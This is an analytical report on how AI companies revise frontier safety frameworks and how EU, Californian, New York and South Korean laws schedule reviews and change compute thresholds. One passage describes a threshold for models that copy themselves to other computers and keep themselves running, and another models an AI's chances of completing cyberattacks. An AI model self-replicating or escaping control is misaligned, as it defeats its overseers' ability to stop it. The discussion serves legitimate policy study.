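Anthropic has also had to make some changes in two documents. Besides its main policy, it keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements, including those of California's law, and published four versions of it between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in the main policy on 26 May and in the compliance framework on 8 June, and its threshold for AI research in the main policy on 8 July and in the framework on 24 July, a gap of about two weeks each time.

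### Longer intervals at Microsoft and Naver

Microsoft promised a discussion every six months in its first framework, from February 2025. A year later, it changed the interval to "at least every twelve months". Zhu reproduces the change log entry, in which Microsoft gives the reason as "to align with regulatory obligations".

Those obligations most likely come from the EU's code of practice, which requires companies that sign it to assess their frameworks at least once every twelve months. Microsoft could have kept its six-month interval and still complied, but it doubled the interval to twelve months to match the code.

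Microsoft has halved how often it commits to reviewing its framework, without committing to more thorough reviews. There is a reasonable case for reviewing less often, since one thorough assessment a year, with fresh evidence on threats and safeguards, could be worth more than two short meetings. But Microsoft still promises only "an explicit discussion" of how the framework may need to improve.

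Version 2.0 of Naver's framework, published in July 2026, dropped its goal of quarterly testing and the rule that a sixfold rise in performance would bring a test forward. Naver now assesses a system's likely impact before launch and evaluates it again afterwards, using separate criteria for context, use and impact. This may suit a company whose products differ widely in risk, but outsiders no longer have a fixed schedule for checking whether Naver's tests are late.

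Google's current rules also tie testing to releases. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities that could undermine its case for accepting the risks. It sets warning thresholds slightly below its main ones, in case a model crosses a main threshold before the next assessment. If progress speeds up enough to make that margin inadequate, Google "may" test more often or move the warning thresholds. That is a sensible response to rapid change, but it lets Google decide when the margin is too small.

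### How the twelve frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' 2025 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

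None of the criteria is specifically about how often a company revises its framework. The closest one concerns how often it tests its models:

| Company | Score for testing frequency |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% |
| Naver | 90% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| G42, Magic | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% |
| Amazon, Cohere, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | 0% |

A score of zero means the framework contained nothing on the subject. Anthropic got full marks for combining a fixed period with a measure of growth in computation, and Naver scored nearly as high for its quarterly goal and sixfold rule. By July 2026, both companies had dropped the rules that earned them these scores.

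Testing frequency accounts for only 1.25% of a company's total score under the weights that Stelling and colleagues chose. Anthropic's total would have fallen by about one point if its framework had not mentioned testing frequency at all. A company can therefore rank high without a timetable for testing, as OpenAI did when it came second overall with 33%.

Another criterion is whether a company has a way to add risks discovered after release to its models of how harm could happen. Without such a process, a company could hold every review on time and still consider only the risks it had in mind when it wrote the framework. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Meta scored highest, at 75%, because it provided for adding new areas of risk and designing tests for them.

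A company that hasn't revised its framework may still have committed to regular audits and reports. G42 has published one version of its framework, which provides for annual external compliance audits and internal reports on test results at least every six months. On paper, G42 has more fixed deadlines than some companies that have revised their frameworks several times.

These scores measure written promises, and Stelling and colleagues warn that companies may do better or worse than they promise. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a published summary of a model's abilities and test results), although it had promised to share its evaluation results.

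The assessment also became outdated quickly. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 90% for its description of its governance, partly because of the six-monthly discussions. Microsoft made these yearly about two months after the paper first appeared. By early July 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI had replaced their texts, which were six of the twelve that the paper scored.

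The five companies that Stelling and colleagues identify as leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) had all revised their frameworks at least once, and the only companies that had not were five outside this group. This is mildly reassuring, since a framework should go out of date more slowly at a company whose models are well below its thresholds. It is less reassuring about OpenAI, which had gone longer without a new version than any of the other leaders.

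### Why promises grew longer as revisions became more frequent

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from confusing how often companies test their models with how often they review their frameworks. Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests and then revised its policy more often, but it had never promised to revise the policy on a schedule. Microsoft lengthened its review interval, but it has revised its framework only once. No company in the table has both lengthened the interval for reviewing its framework and started revising it more often.

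The seven companies that have revised their safety frameworks published one new version in 2024, eight in 2025 and ten in the first seven months of 2026. These totals overstate how widely revisions have sped up. Few frameworks existed to revise in 2024, one of the eight versions in 2025 was an xAI draft that replaced another draft after ten days, and Anthropic published half of the 2026 versions. Google's revisions have become slightly more frequent, but the other companies have published too few versions to show a trend.

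Tests became less frequent while edits to the frameworks' text did not, partly because a company can rewrite a definition in a few days, whereas specialists need much longer to test a model thoroughly. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for dropping quarterly tests in 2024. It gave a similar one in July 2026 for letting reports describe the company as it stood up to 30 days earlier, so that staff would not have to include recent developments at short notice. The argument is convenient for companies but plausible.

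Many of the recent revisions were also small. Zhu counted 86 material changes in Anthropic's February rewrite and only five in the version that followed in April. The later versions seem mainly to fix problems in the new document. Anthropic attributes them to readers' questions, internal discussion and a better understanding of particular threats, and does not mention a jump in capability or an incident. Several revisions in quick succession show that a company is still working on its policy, but they are weak evidence that the policy is keeping up with the models.

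Companies also have a legal reason to be careful about committing to dates. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Because a company can revise early without breaking a promise but breaks one if it tests three days late, its lawyers have good reason to recommend long intervals, or no fixed interval, however often its staff expect to do the work.

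Legal deadlines can also prompt revisions. xAI published a new version on 30 December 2025, two days before the Californian law took effect, and Anthropic published the first version of its compliance framework on 19 December. The timing doesn't prove that the law caused these releases, but it resembles the rush before the French summit. Together with Microsoft's change, it suggests that an outside rule can make companies act by a deadline but can also lead some to do only what the rule requires.

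A less charitable explanation is that companies loosen the promises that could embarrass them and keep the freedom to edit everything else. The dates fit this explanation about as well as they fit the one about cost. Knowing how often companies test their models when they aren't required to would help decide between the two, but companies publish little about that.

For released models, a fixed interval may matter less than it used to. Anthropic publishes a system card, its version of a model card, with each new model, so frequent releases can produce test results more often than a six-month rule would. For models used only internally, however, Anthropic promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. Its regular reports cover internal models that meet a similar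 condition, and always cover any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Those 30 days start only when Anthropic reaches that judgment, whereas testing on a fixed date happens even if no one suspects a problem. The difference became more important in November 2026, when the company paused the general release of new advanced models, because a launch prompts a system card and a model kept inside the company has no launch.

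## What review dates do AI laws set?

AI laws set review dates that companies can't postpone, but most of these dates are deadlines for reports, and few require anyone to change a rule. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) both work this way. Expiry dates appear mainly in bills before the US Congress.

### The EU AI Act's calendar

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, such as using AI to exploit people's vulnerabilities. "High-risk" systems carry heavier duties, and they include systems for particular uses in eight sensitive areas, such as employment and law enforcement, listed in Annex III. Separate rules cover general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 112* page sets out when the Commission, the EU's executive, must review all this:

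| Deadline | Repeats | What the Commission must assess |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year after August 2024 | Yearly | The list of banned practices and the list of high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Every 4 years | New areas for the high-risk list, transparency duties and supervision; progress on energy-efficiency standards for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2028 | Every 3 years | Voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk |
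| 2 August 2028 | Once | Whether the AI Office, the Commission's own enforcement body, has enough powers |
| 2 August 2029 | Every 4 years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate AI agency |
| 2 August 2031 | Once | Enforcement |

The Commission must also propose amendments "if necessary", but it decides whether they are needed, and Parliament and the Council decide whether to adopt them. Article 112 sets no consequence for missing a review date.

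The yearly review does not cover the rules for the most capable models. Their developers' duties are first due for a full review in the 2029 report on the whole Act, five years after it came into force.

In 2026 the EU moved several of the Act's other dates with an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The rules for the uses in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, are delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028. The recitals, the explanatory part of the law, attribute the delays to late technical standards and late preparations by national governments (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), reproduced by the Future of Life Institute).

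A fixed review date can come too early as well as too late. The amending law delayed the rules but did not change the review dates in Article 112, so the reviews will have less experience to draw on. The Commission's 2028 evaluations are due on the day the product rules begin to apply. By the 2029 review, the Annex III rules will have applied for 20 months instead of the 36 originally planned, and the product rules for 12 instead of 24.

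The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first postponed rules would have applied. The process took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 for the original Act. Both institutions had a reason to hurry because the deadline was approaching, and an amendment without a deadline could easily take longer.

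### What the first yearly review produced

The European Commission finished its first yearly review under the EU AI Act on 20 May 2026, more than nine months after the Act's first anniversary. Its staff had consulted national governments in May and June 2025 and examined 3,791 incidents that an OECD database recorded between January 2024 and 31 May 2025. The newest incident data were therefore almost a year old when the Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) came out.

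Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or were already covered by other EU laws. The staff looked more closely at about 30% of the incidents. Most governments at the consultation on banned practices saw no need to change the list, and many thought the same of the high-risk list. Their reason was that the bans had applied for only a few months and nobody was enforcing them yet, while the high-risk rules had not started. One government suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought other EU laws covered the danger well enough, but marked the subject for monitoring.

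The review identified one potential gap in the bans. The existing bans on manipulating and exploiting people didn't cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, because these systems don't manipulate their victims into doing anything.

By then, lawmakers were already closing this gap. Parliament and the Council had provisionally agreed on the Omnibus on 7 May (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission announced proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*), and the final text bans such systems from 2 December 2026. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the new bans and used the wrong process instead of the legitimate one already provided in Article 112.

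Waiting for the review would have let lawmakers see the Commission's evidence first, but it would have delayed the bans. Only new legislation can change the list of banned practices, so the report would only have started the process. If the Commission had proposed the bans on the day it published the report, and the proposal had moved as fast as the Omnibus, the bans would have applied from about June 2027, six months later than they did.

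### Changing the EU's compute threshold

The Commission can change the Act's compute threshold by delegated act. If a general-purpose model is trained with more computation than this threshold, the Act presumes that it has "high impact capabilities" and puts its developer under the strictest duties. The threshold was still 10²⁵ operations as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission must amend it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but the Act sets no date for this, and the threshold stays at 10²⁵ if the Commission does nothing.

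After the Commission adopts a delegated act, it notifies Parliament and the Council. Either can block the act within three months or extend that period by another three. The act takes effect if neither objects in that time, or earlier if both confirm that they won't object. Scrutiny therefore usually takes three to six months, on top of the time the Commission needs to prepare the act. A delegated act that needed the full six months would be only about two months faster than the Omnibus, though far faster than the original Act.

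The Commission's power to do this lasts five years from 1 August 2024, and the Commission must report on it at least nine months before the period ends. Unlike a power with an ordinary sunset clause, it renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the period ends. Either can also revoke the power at any time, but delegated acts already in force would remain valid.

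The same procedure covers the list of high-risk uses. The Commission can add a use within one of the eight existing areas if it is at least as risky as those already listed, but adding a ninth area takes legislation. Article 112 requires the yearly reviews only until the delegation period ends, so if Parliament or the Council refused to renew the delegation in 2029, the Commission would apparently lose both its yearly duty to review the lists and its power to change one of them.

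### The EU's code of practice

For general-purpose models, the tightest deadlines are in the voluntary code of practice. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, covers the most advanced models. Developers that sign the chapter must assess their safety frameworks every 12 months, counting from when they put a model on the market. They must do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that they are failing to follow it, or that either will soon be true. Examples of such grounds include a serious incident involving a similar model at another company, and safeguards that have become much less effective.

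In the assessment, the company must first consider whether the framework suits its current models and how it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. Looking 12 months ahead is sensible for a yearly assessment, since the framework has to last until the next one. The company must then list any occasions on which it failed to follow the framework and give the reasons.

If the assessment shows that the framework needs an update, the company must make it "without undue delay". Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the text has changed. The company must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update.

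Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. These estimates could make the yearly assessment more useful, because if a company expected to reach a tier in 2028 and reaches it in 2026, its staff have reason to question the rest of the framework.

Reports on individual models are due more often. A company must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model hasn't changed, is about as safe as a suitable reference model or safer, or the company will release a more capable one within a month. If the company changes a model on the market in a way that undermines its case for accepting the risks, it must finish the new report before releasing the change.

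The code itself has a longer review interval. The AI Office will review it at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so the first review is due by July 2027. The Office may then propose changes, and signatories will be "invited to sign the updated code", so an update applies to each company only once it agrees. Signatories can also withdraw at any time. A developer that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act, but must show the AI Office how it does so by other means.

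The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter recommended reviews about every two years, plus emergency updates that could take effect immediately in rare cases. The Commission has so far said only that the AI Office "may propose a streamlined process", and that it can issue guidance between reviews. The chairs also warned in 2025 that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow developments at the frontier of AI, and recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

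### California's two review cycles

SB 53 puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. These developers must review their framework at least once a year (Mayer Brown, 2025) and update it "as appropriate", so a company can comply by reviewing its framework without changing it.

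When a large developer makes a material change to its framework, California gives it 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The framework must also include criteria for triggering updates, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). California thus lets each developer choose its own review trigger.

Outsiders may still struggle to tell what has changed. Zhu notes that neither California nor the EU requires a company to list each change to its commitments. In the revisions Zhu coded, companies' own accounts didn't clearly identify 64% of material changes, and they omitted 30% of material changes even in general terms. Many of these revisions predate the Californian law, so the figures reflect the companies' habits more than the law's effect.

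Two more recent cases suggest the problem continues. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts from its website, so readers can't check the changelog against them. Zhu also found no account of xAI's four revisions. The last was in June 2026, almost six months after the duty to publish a justification began. Whether xAI broke the law depends partly on whether its changes were material, a term the statute doesn't define.

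SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule", in the words of a California Legislature analysis. The default interval is half the six months set by the code of practice, but a company can propose a longer one. The summaries do not go to the public.

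The state's own review cycle is much slower. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers. It must consider whether developers could tell before training a model that the law would apply to them, and whether outsiders could verify it. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of official reports, lists yearly deadlines up to 2039 and no end date. It doesn't yet list any report as filed.

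The department can only recommend a new threshold, and the Legislature has to pass a bill to adopt it. If the department recommends one in January 2027, an ordinary bill passed that year would take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgent bill can take effect at once but needs a two-thirds majority. The department stopped accepting public comments for its first report on 1 June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, so an ordinary bill would take effect about 19 months after comments closed. Six months after that deadline, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The department can still consider such evidence on its own initiative.

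An earlier California bill, *SB 1047*, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, which is faster than passing a new law each time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, legislators keep control of who is covered, and each change takes about a year.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. More than ten months after the law took effect, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still list several basic questions as open, including which companies such policies should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. California also needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate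 models and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

The Carnegie report is a guide to carrying out the law, and it came too early to judge how well the law works. California's first yearly summary of incidents and the first recommendations on definitions are both due on 1 January 2027, so the evidence has not yet been through a full review cycle. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state's Office of Emergency Services. They know the subject well, but they now work for organisations with a stake in how the law turns out.

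### New York and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act was introduced in March 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months later. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to review their safety protocols every year, taking account of changes in their models' capabilities and in industry practice. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report every year.

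South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires the science ministry to draw up a national AI plan every three years, but this is a policy plan, not a review of the Act. The Act's safety duties apply to systems trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold set by presidential decree. The government can change the decree without a vote in the National Assembly, normally after at least 40 days' public notice. On paper, that makes South Korea's threshold easier to change than California's or the EU's, but the government still has to decide to change it.

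| Rule | Who can change it | If nobody acts | Time from formal proposal to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU list of banned practices | Parliament and the Council, after a Commission proposal | The list stays | 8 months to enter into force in 2026, plus 4 before the new bans applied |
| EU compute threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | 10²⁵ stays | Usually 3 to 6 months after adoption |
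| EU power to make delegated acts | Parliament or the Council can end it | It renews for 5 years | None needed |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office proposes and each company decides whether to sign | The current code stays | No set time |
| SB 53's definitions | California's Legislature | 10²⁶ stays | About 12 months, judging by SB 53 itself |
| South Korea's compute threshold | The government, by decree | 10²⁶ stays | At least 40 days, normally |
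| A company's safety framework | The company | The text stays, but the company must still review it yearly under SB 53 or the EU code | As fast as the company chooses |

Companies can therefore change their frameworks much faster than any of these governments can change the rules that govern them. This helps when a company wants to add a safeguard against a new risk, but a company can also weaken a safeguard just as quickly. In California, the public might not see the changed framework for up to 30 days.

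### Laws with an expiry date

Some US federal bills would make Congress revisit a programme by setting a date for it to end. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced the same month, would let AI companies apply for renewable two-year waivers from federal rules.

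Inaction would have opposite effects under the two bills. If Congress did not renew the testing programme, developers would no longer have to take part, however well it had worked. If officials did not renew a waiver, the company would have to follow the ordinary rules again. An expiry date puts the burden of securing renewal on whoever wants the arrangement to continue, which means supporters of oversight for the testing programme and the company for a waiver.

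The best-known expiry date was in a proposed ban on state AI laws. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters wanted to spare companies from differing state rules while Congress worked on a national approach. Opponents, including many state attorneys general, objected that the ban would leave people unprotected in the meantime, since nothing in the provision required Congress to pass a national law. A compromise to shorten the ban to five years failed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

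The ban had an end date but no scheduled review before then. If it had become law that July, California and New York might have had to wait until 2035 to enforce the laws they later passed. A state that discovered a new danger in the second year would have had to wait another eight years or persuade Congress to act.

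## How far does AI move between reviews, and what goes out of date first?

If a measure of capability doubles every *d*, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over a review interval *T*. Two of METR's estimates for time horizons give a reasonable range for *d*, from about 130 days for models released since 2023 to about seven months for the record from 2019 to early 2025.

| Review interval | Growth if *d* is 130 days | Growth if *d* is 7 months |
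|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 7 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 49 times | 11 times |
| 48 months | About 2,400 times | 116 times |

People who disagree about the pace of AI can still agree on what a quarterly review would have to deal with. But after 2029, the European Commission must review the whole AI Act only every four years, and over four years the two estimates differ by a factor of about 20.

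The formula also works backwards. Someone who wants to hold growth between reviews to a factor of *F* needs an interval of

*T* = *d* × log₂ *F*

Fourfold growth is two doublings, so the interval is 260 days at the faster pace and 14 months at the slower one. Subtracting the time *c* needed to agree and adopt a change leaves *d* × log₂ *F* − *c*. The table below uses 12 months for *c*, roughly what an ordinary bill takes in California.

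| Growth allowed | *d* = 130 days, no delay | *d* = 130 days, 12-month delay | *d* = 7 months, no delay | *d* = 7 months, 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | None | 7 months | None |
| 4 times | 9 months | None | 14 months | 2 months |
| 10 times | 14 months | 2 months | 23 months | 11 months |

"None" means that growth would pass the limit even if officials reviewed the rule every day. In those cases, only a faster procedure for changing the rule would help.

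### Why these multiples are not forecasts

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but doubling times have changed. If a measure doubles every seven months for the first half of a year and every three and a half months for the second half, it grows by a factor of 5.9 over the year, instead of the 3.3 in the table. A rule-maker who used the table to set the review interval at the start of that year would have allowed for far too little growth.

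Even after the pace of AI progress has changed, different measures can give different sizes and dates for the change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration in its capabilities index at 90%, starting in April 2024, and the acceleration in METR's time horizons at 40%, starting that October.

The pace can differ between companies too. In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated Epoch AI's scores by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. The industry's best score seemed to start rising faster in 2024 because OpenAI was in the lead at the time. If this is right, a company that bases its review interval on the industry's trend could misjudge how fast its own models are improving for a year or more.

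Over the longest intervals, the measure may stop working. If models can now complete 40-hour tasks half the time, 2,400-fold growth would bring them to tasks that take one person about 48 working years, and nobody has timed a person on such a task. The bottom row of the first table supports only the conclusion that a rule-maker can't foresee what AI will be like in four years.

Danger also doesn't grow in proportion to the time horizon. METR's curve converts a horizon into a chance of success. With the same invented steepness as in the earlier example (a *β* of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2), a model with a five-hour horizon has a 23% chance of completing a cyberattack that would take an expert 20 hours. The chance is 77% with an 80-hour horizon and 92% with a 320-hour horizon. The horizon grows 64-fold from the first model to the last, but the chance of success grows only fourfold because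 it can't rise above 100%.

An attack becomes a serious risk sooner if the attacker can easily retry it. With ten independent attempts, an attacker using the five-hour model would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance would be lower because real attempts are not independent, and a model often fails the same task every time. Still, this attack could be a serious risk well before the horizon reaches 20 hours. Some other harms depend much less on the horizon. Making a biological weapon, for example, also requires materials, equipment and practical skill.

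### A full cycle at a company and in a law

An outdated rule stays in force until someone notices the problem, people draft a change, and the change takes effect. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is one example. On 10 February 2026, the company wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the old threshold. It had said the same about its previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, so it had noticed the problem even earlier.

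A new threshold came into force 14 days later, as part of a rewrite that must have been under way for some time. Anthropic then corrected it on 2 April and 8 July. None of these versions had to wait before taking effect. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

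SB 53's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is an example from law. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold one-tenth as high for large developers, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

| | Anthropic's automated-research threshold | SB 53's compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | By 10 February 2026 | By June 2026, at Anthropic |
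| Drafting | First text 24 February; corrections 2 April and 8 July | Recommendation due by 1 January 2027; bill during 2027 |
| Taking effect | Same day | 1 January 2028 |
| Total | 148 days | About 19 months |
| Growth if *d* is 130 days | 2.2 times | 22 times |
| Growth if *d* is 7 months | 1.6 times | 6.6 times |

The Californian dates are optimistic because they assume that the state's Department of Technology will recommend a new threshold in its first report and that legislators will adopt it on their first attempt.

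People outside the company also took longer to notice that the threshold was failing, because AI companies usually keep the computation behind their models secret for competitive reasons. Outsiders had good evidence only after Kaplan disclosed Anthropic's figures on 4 December.

### Which parts fail first

Companies change much of a framework when they revise it. In the twelve revisions that Zhu traced in full, they materially changed 306 of 536 existing commitments (57%), with a commitment counted once for each revision it faced. Anthropic's October 2024 revision left 16 of the 73 commitments in its first policy intact, and the February 2026 rewrite left 9 of 69 intact.

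Companies made some of these changes because they wanted to promise less, and the commitments concerned may have been perfectly up to date. Where there is evidence that a part had stopped working, or that its author thought so, the speeds differ widely:

| Part of the commitment | Example | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline test scores | Magic's coding scores, July 2024 | Weeks |
| Definition of a new kind of threshold | Anthropic's automated-research threshold, February 2026 | 37 days, then another 97 |
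| Testing methods | Anthropic's rules on how to test, September 2023 | 13 months |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations, in US policy since October 2023 | More than 2 years as a number, but 5 months as Californian law |
| Description of who could do what harm | Anthropic's threshold for helping people with basic scientific training make weapons, in use by March 2025 | Main wording still in use |
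| Named roles and reporting channels | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, September 2023 | Still in use |

This ranking relies heavily on Anthropic, which has published more versions of its safety commitments than any other company and more of its reasons for changing them. It also ranks the parts by when people reacted to problems. A part can fail long before anyone revises it, and the compute threshold is still in force.

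### Test scores and testing methods

A test can distinguish between models only while they score above chance and below the maximum. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would suggest cheating. A company that had set a trigger at 80% would have learned something when a model passed it in 2023, but the trigger would not have shown how much models improved over the next two years.

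Magic, a company that builds coding models, relied on this kind of trigger. METR noted in March 2025 that Magic and xAI based their policies on numerical benchmarks much more than most other companies did. Magic used LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems that grows as its maintainers add new contests. Its policy listed the scores of the best public models and used them to set a trigger at 50%. If a Magic model passed that score, the company would have to plan a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities before developing the model much further or releasing it.

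Magic replaced the baseline scores within weeks. The 50% trigger was supposed to show when Magic's models were catching up with the best in the world, which worked only while the best models scored about 50%. As other companies' models improved, the best scores rose above the trigger.

A trigger like this is relatively safe when it goes out of date, because it would make Magic start testing earlier than it needed to. But Magic had put off designing its detailed tests until the trigger was reached, so a poor choice of benchmark could delay the rest of the policy. A model could also be good at attacking computer systems but only average at programming contests.

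Anthropic's first policy specified testing methods rather than scores. For instance, testers had to use 1% of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities. They also had to leave a sixfold margin of effective compute below a threshold, so that a model could not cross it before the next test. At ninefold annual growth, a rate Anthropic later gave as an example, a model would use up that margin in about ten months.

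Both rules lasted 13 months. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with more general duties to match the effort a real attacker might make and to estimate informally how further progress would affect the results. It said new research could make a specific method outdated, and that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. Tests chosen in advance might also miss new risks or be far too cautious.

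Under the autonomy threshold in its first policy, Anthropic would have had to adopt stricter safeguards if a model could copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. By October 2024 the company no longer thought that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, called for those safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would lead to more tests. A threshold can therefore go out of date without any model crossing it, if the company that set it changes its mind about the danger.

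These explanations are convenient for Anthropic, because every change gave it more flexibility. But the lapses it reported at the same time give the explanations some support.

### Compute thresholds

The threshold in California's law, 10²⁶ operations, was already two years old when legislators adopted it. President Biden's executive order on AI had used it in October 2023 to decide which developers had to report to the government. Such a threshold is appealing because a developer can calculate how many operations training will take before it begins, whereas no one can test a model's abilities until the model exists.

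A compute threshold goes out of date because the computation needed for any given ability keeps falling. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold, some of them far below, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said recent gains had come largely from better algorithms and that relying on the threshold alone had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

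Leaving out part of the training doesn't explain the figures. SB 53 counts the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Anthropic confirmed that its figures include training after the main run, according to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post points out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models, such as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, having used more.

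Under SB 53, one model above the threshold is enough to make a company with sufficient revenue a "large frontier developer", so because of that exception Anthropic probably still has to maintain a framework. The law also requires a published report on each new frontier model, but it defines these by the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a model below it doesn't need a report, however capable it is. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway. A rival with equally efficient methods and no model above the threshold could avoid the law altogether.

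Lowering the threshold tenfold, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, would offset about 15 months of progress if algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate. But California would need about 19 months from June 2026 to make that change. By January 2028, a developer could match a model that had needed 10²⁶ operations in June 2026 with about 6 × 10²⁴, which is also below the new threshold.

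Whether this counts as failure depends on what the threshold is for. If legislators want to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to keep falling, which will bring in more developers. If they want to cover only a few leading companies, it could stay where it is or even rise as training runs grow. SB 53 makes a lower threshold easier to accept by exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its main duties.

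Anthropic's recommendation is more believable because it goes against the company's short-term interest. McCandlish expects a threshold of 10²⁵ to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. Anthropic can't be sure, since it doesn't know how much computation its rivals use.

The EU has a partial remedy for the same weakness. The Commission can apply the AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models to one below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold, but officials first have to find out about the model.

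Some plans for international agreements would suffer more than either law. For example, backslashN describes a plan that would let researchers publish better algorithms freely, assuming inspectors could monitor every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model with them. If smaller clusters are soon enough to train such a model, inspectors would have many more sites to find. Still, Kaplan has called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company needs a great deal of it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

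### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is on its fifth wording in 21 months. The first, added in October 2024, covered systems that could significantly speed up AI development. In March 2025 Anthropic split it into one threshold for fully automating the work of a junior AI researcher and another for dramatically accelerating progress. The February 2026 rewrite replaced both, and Anthropic corrected the new wording in April and July.

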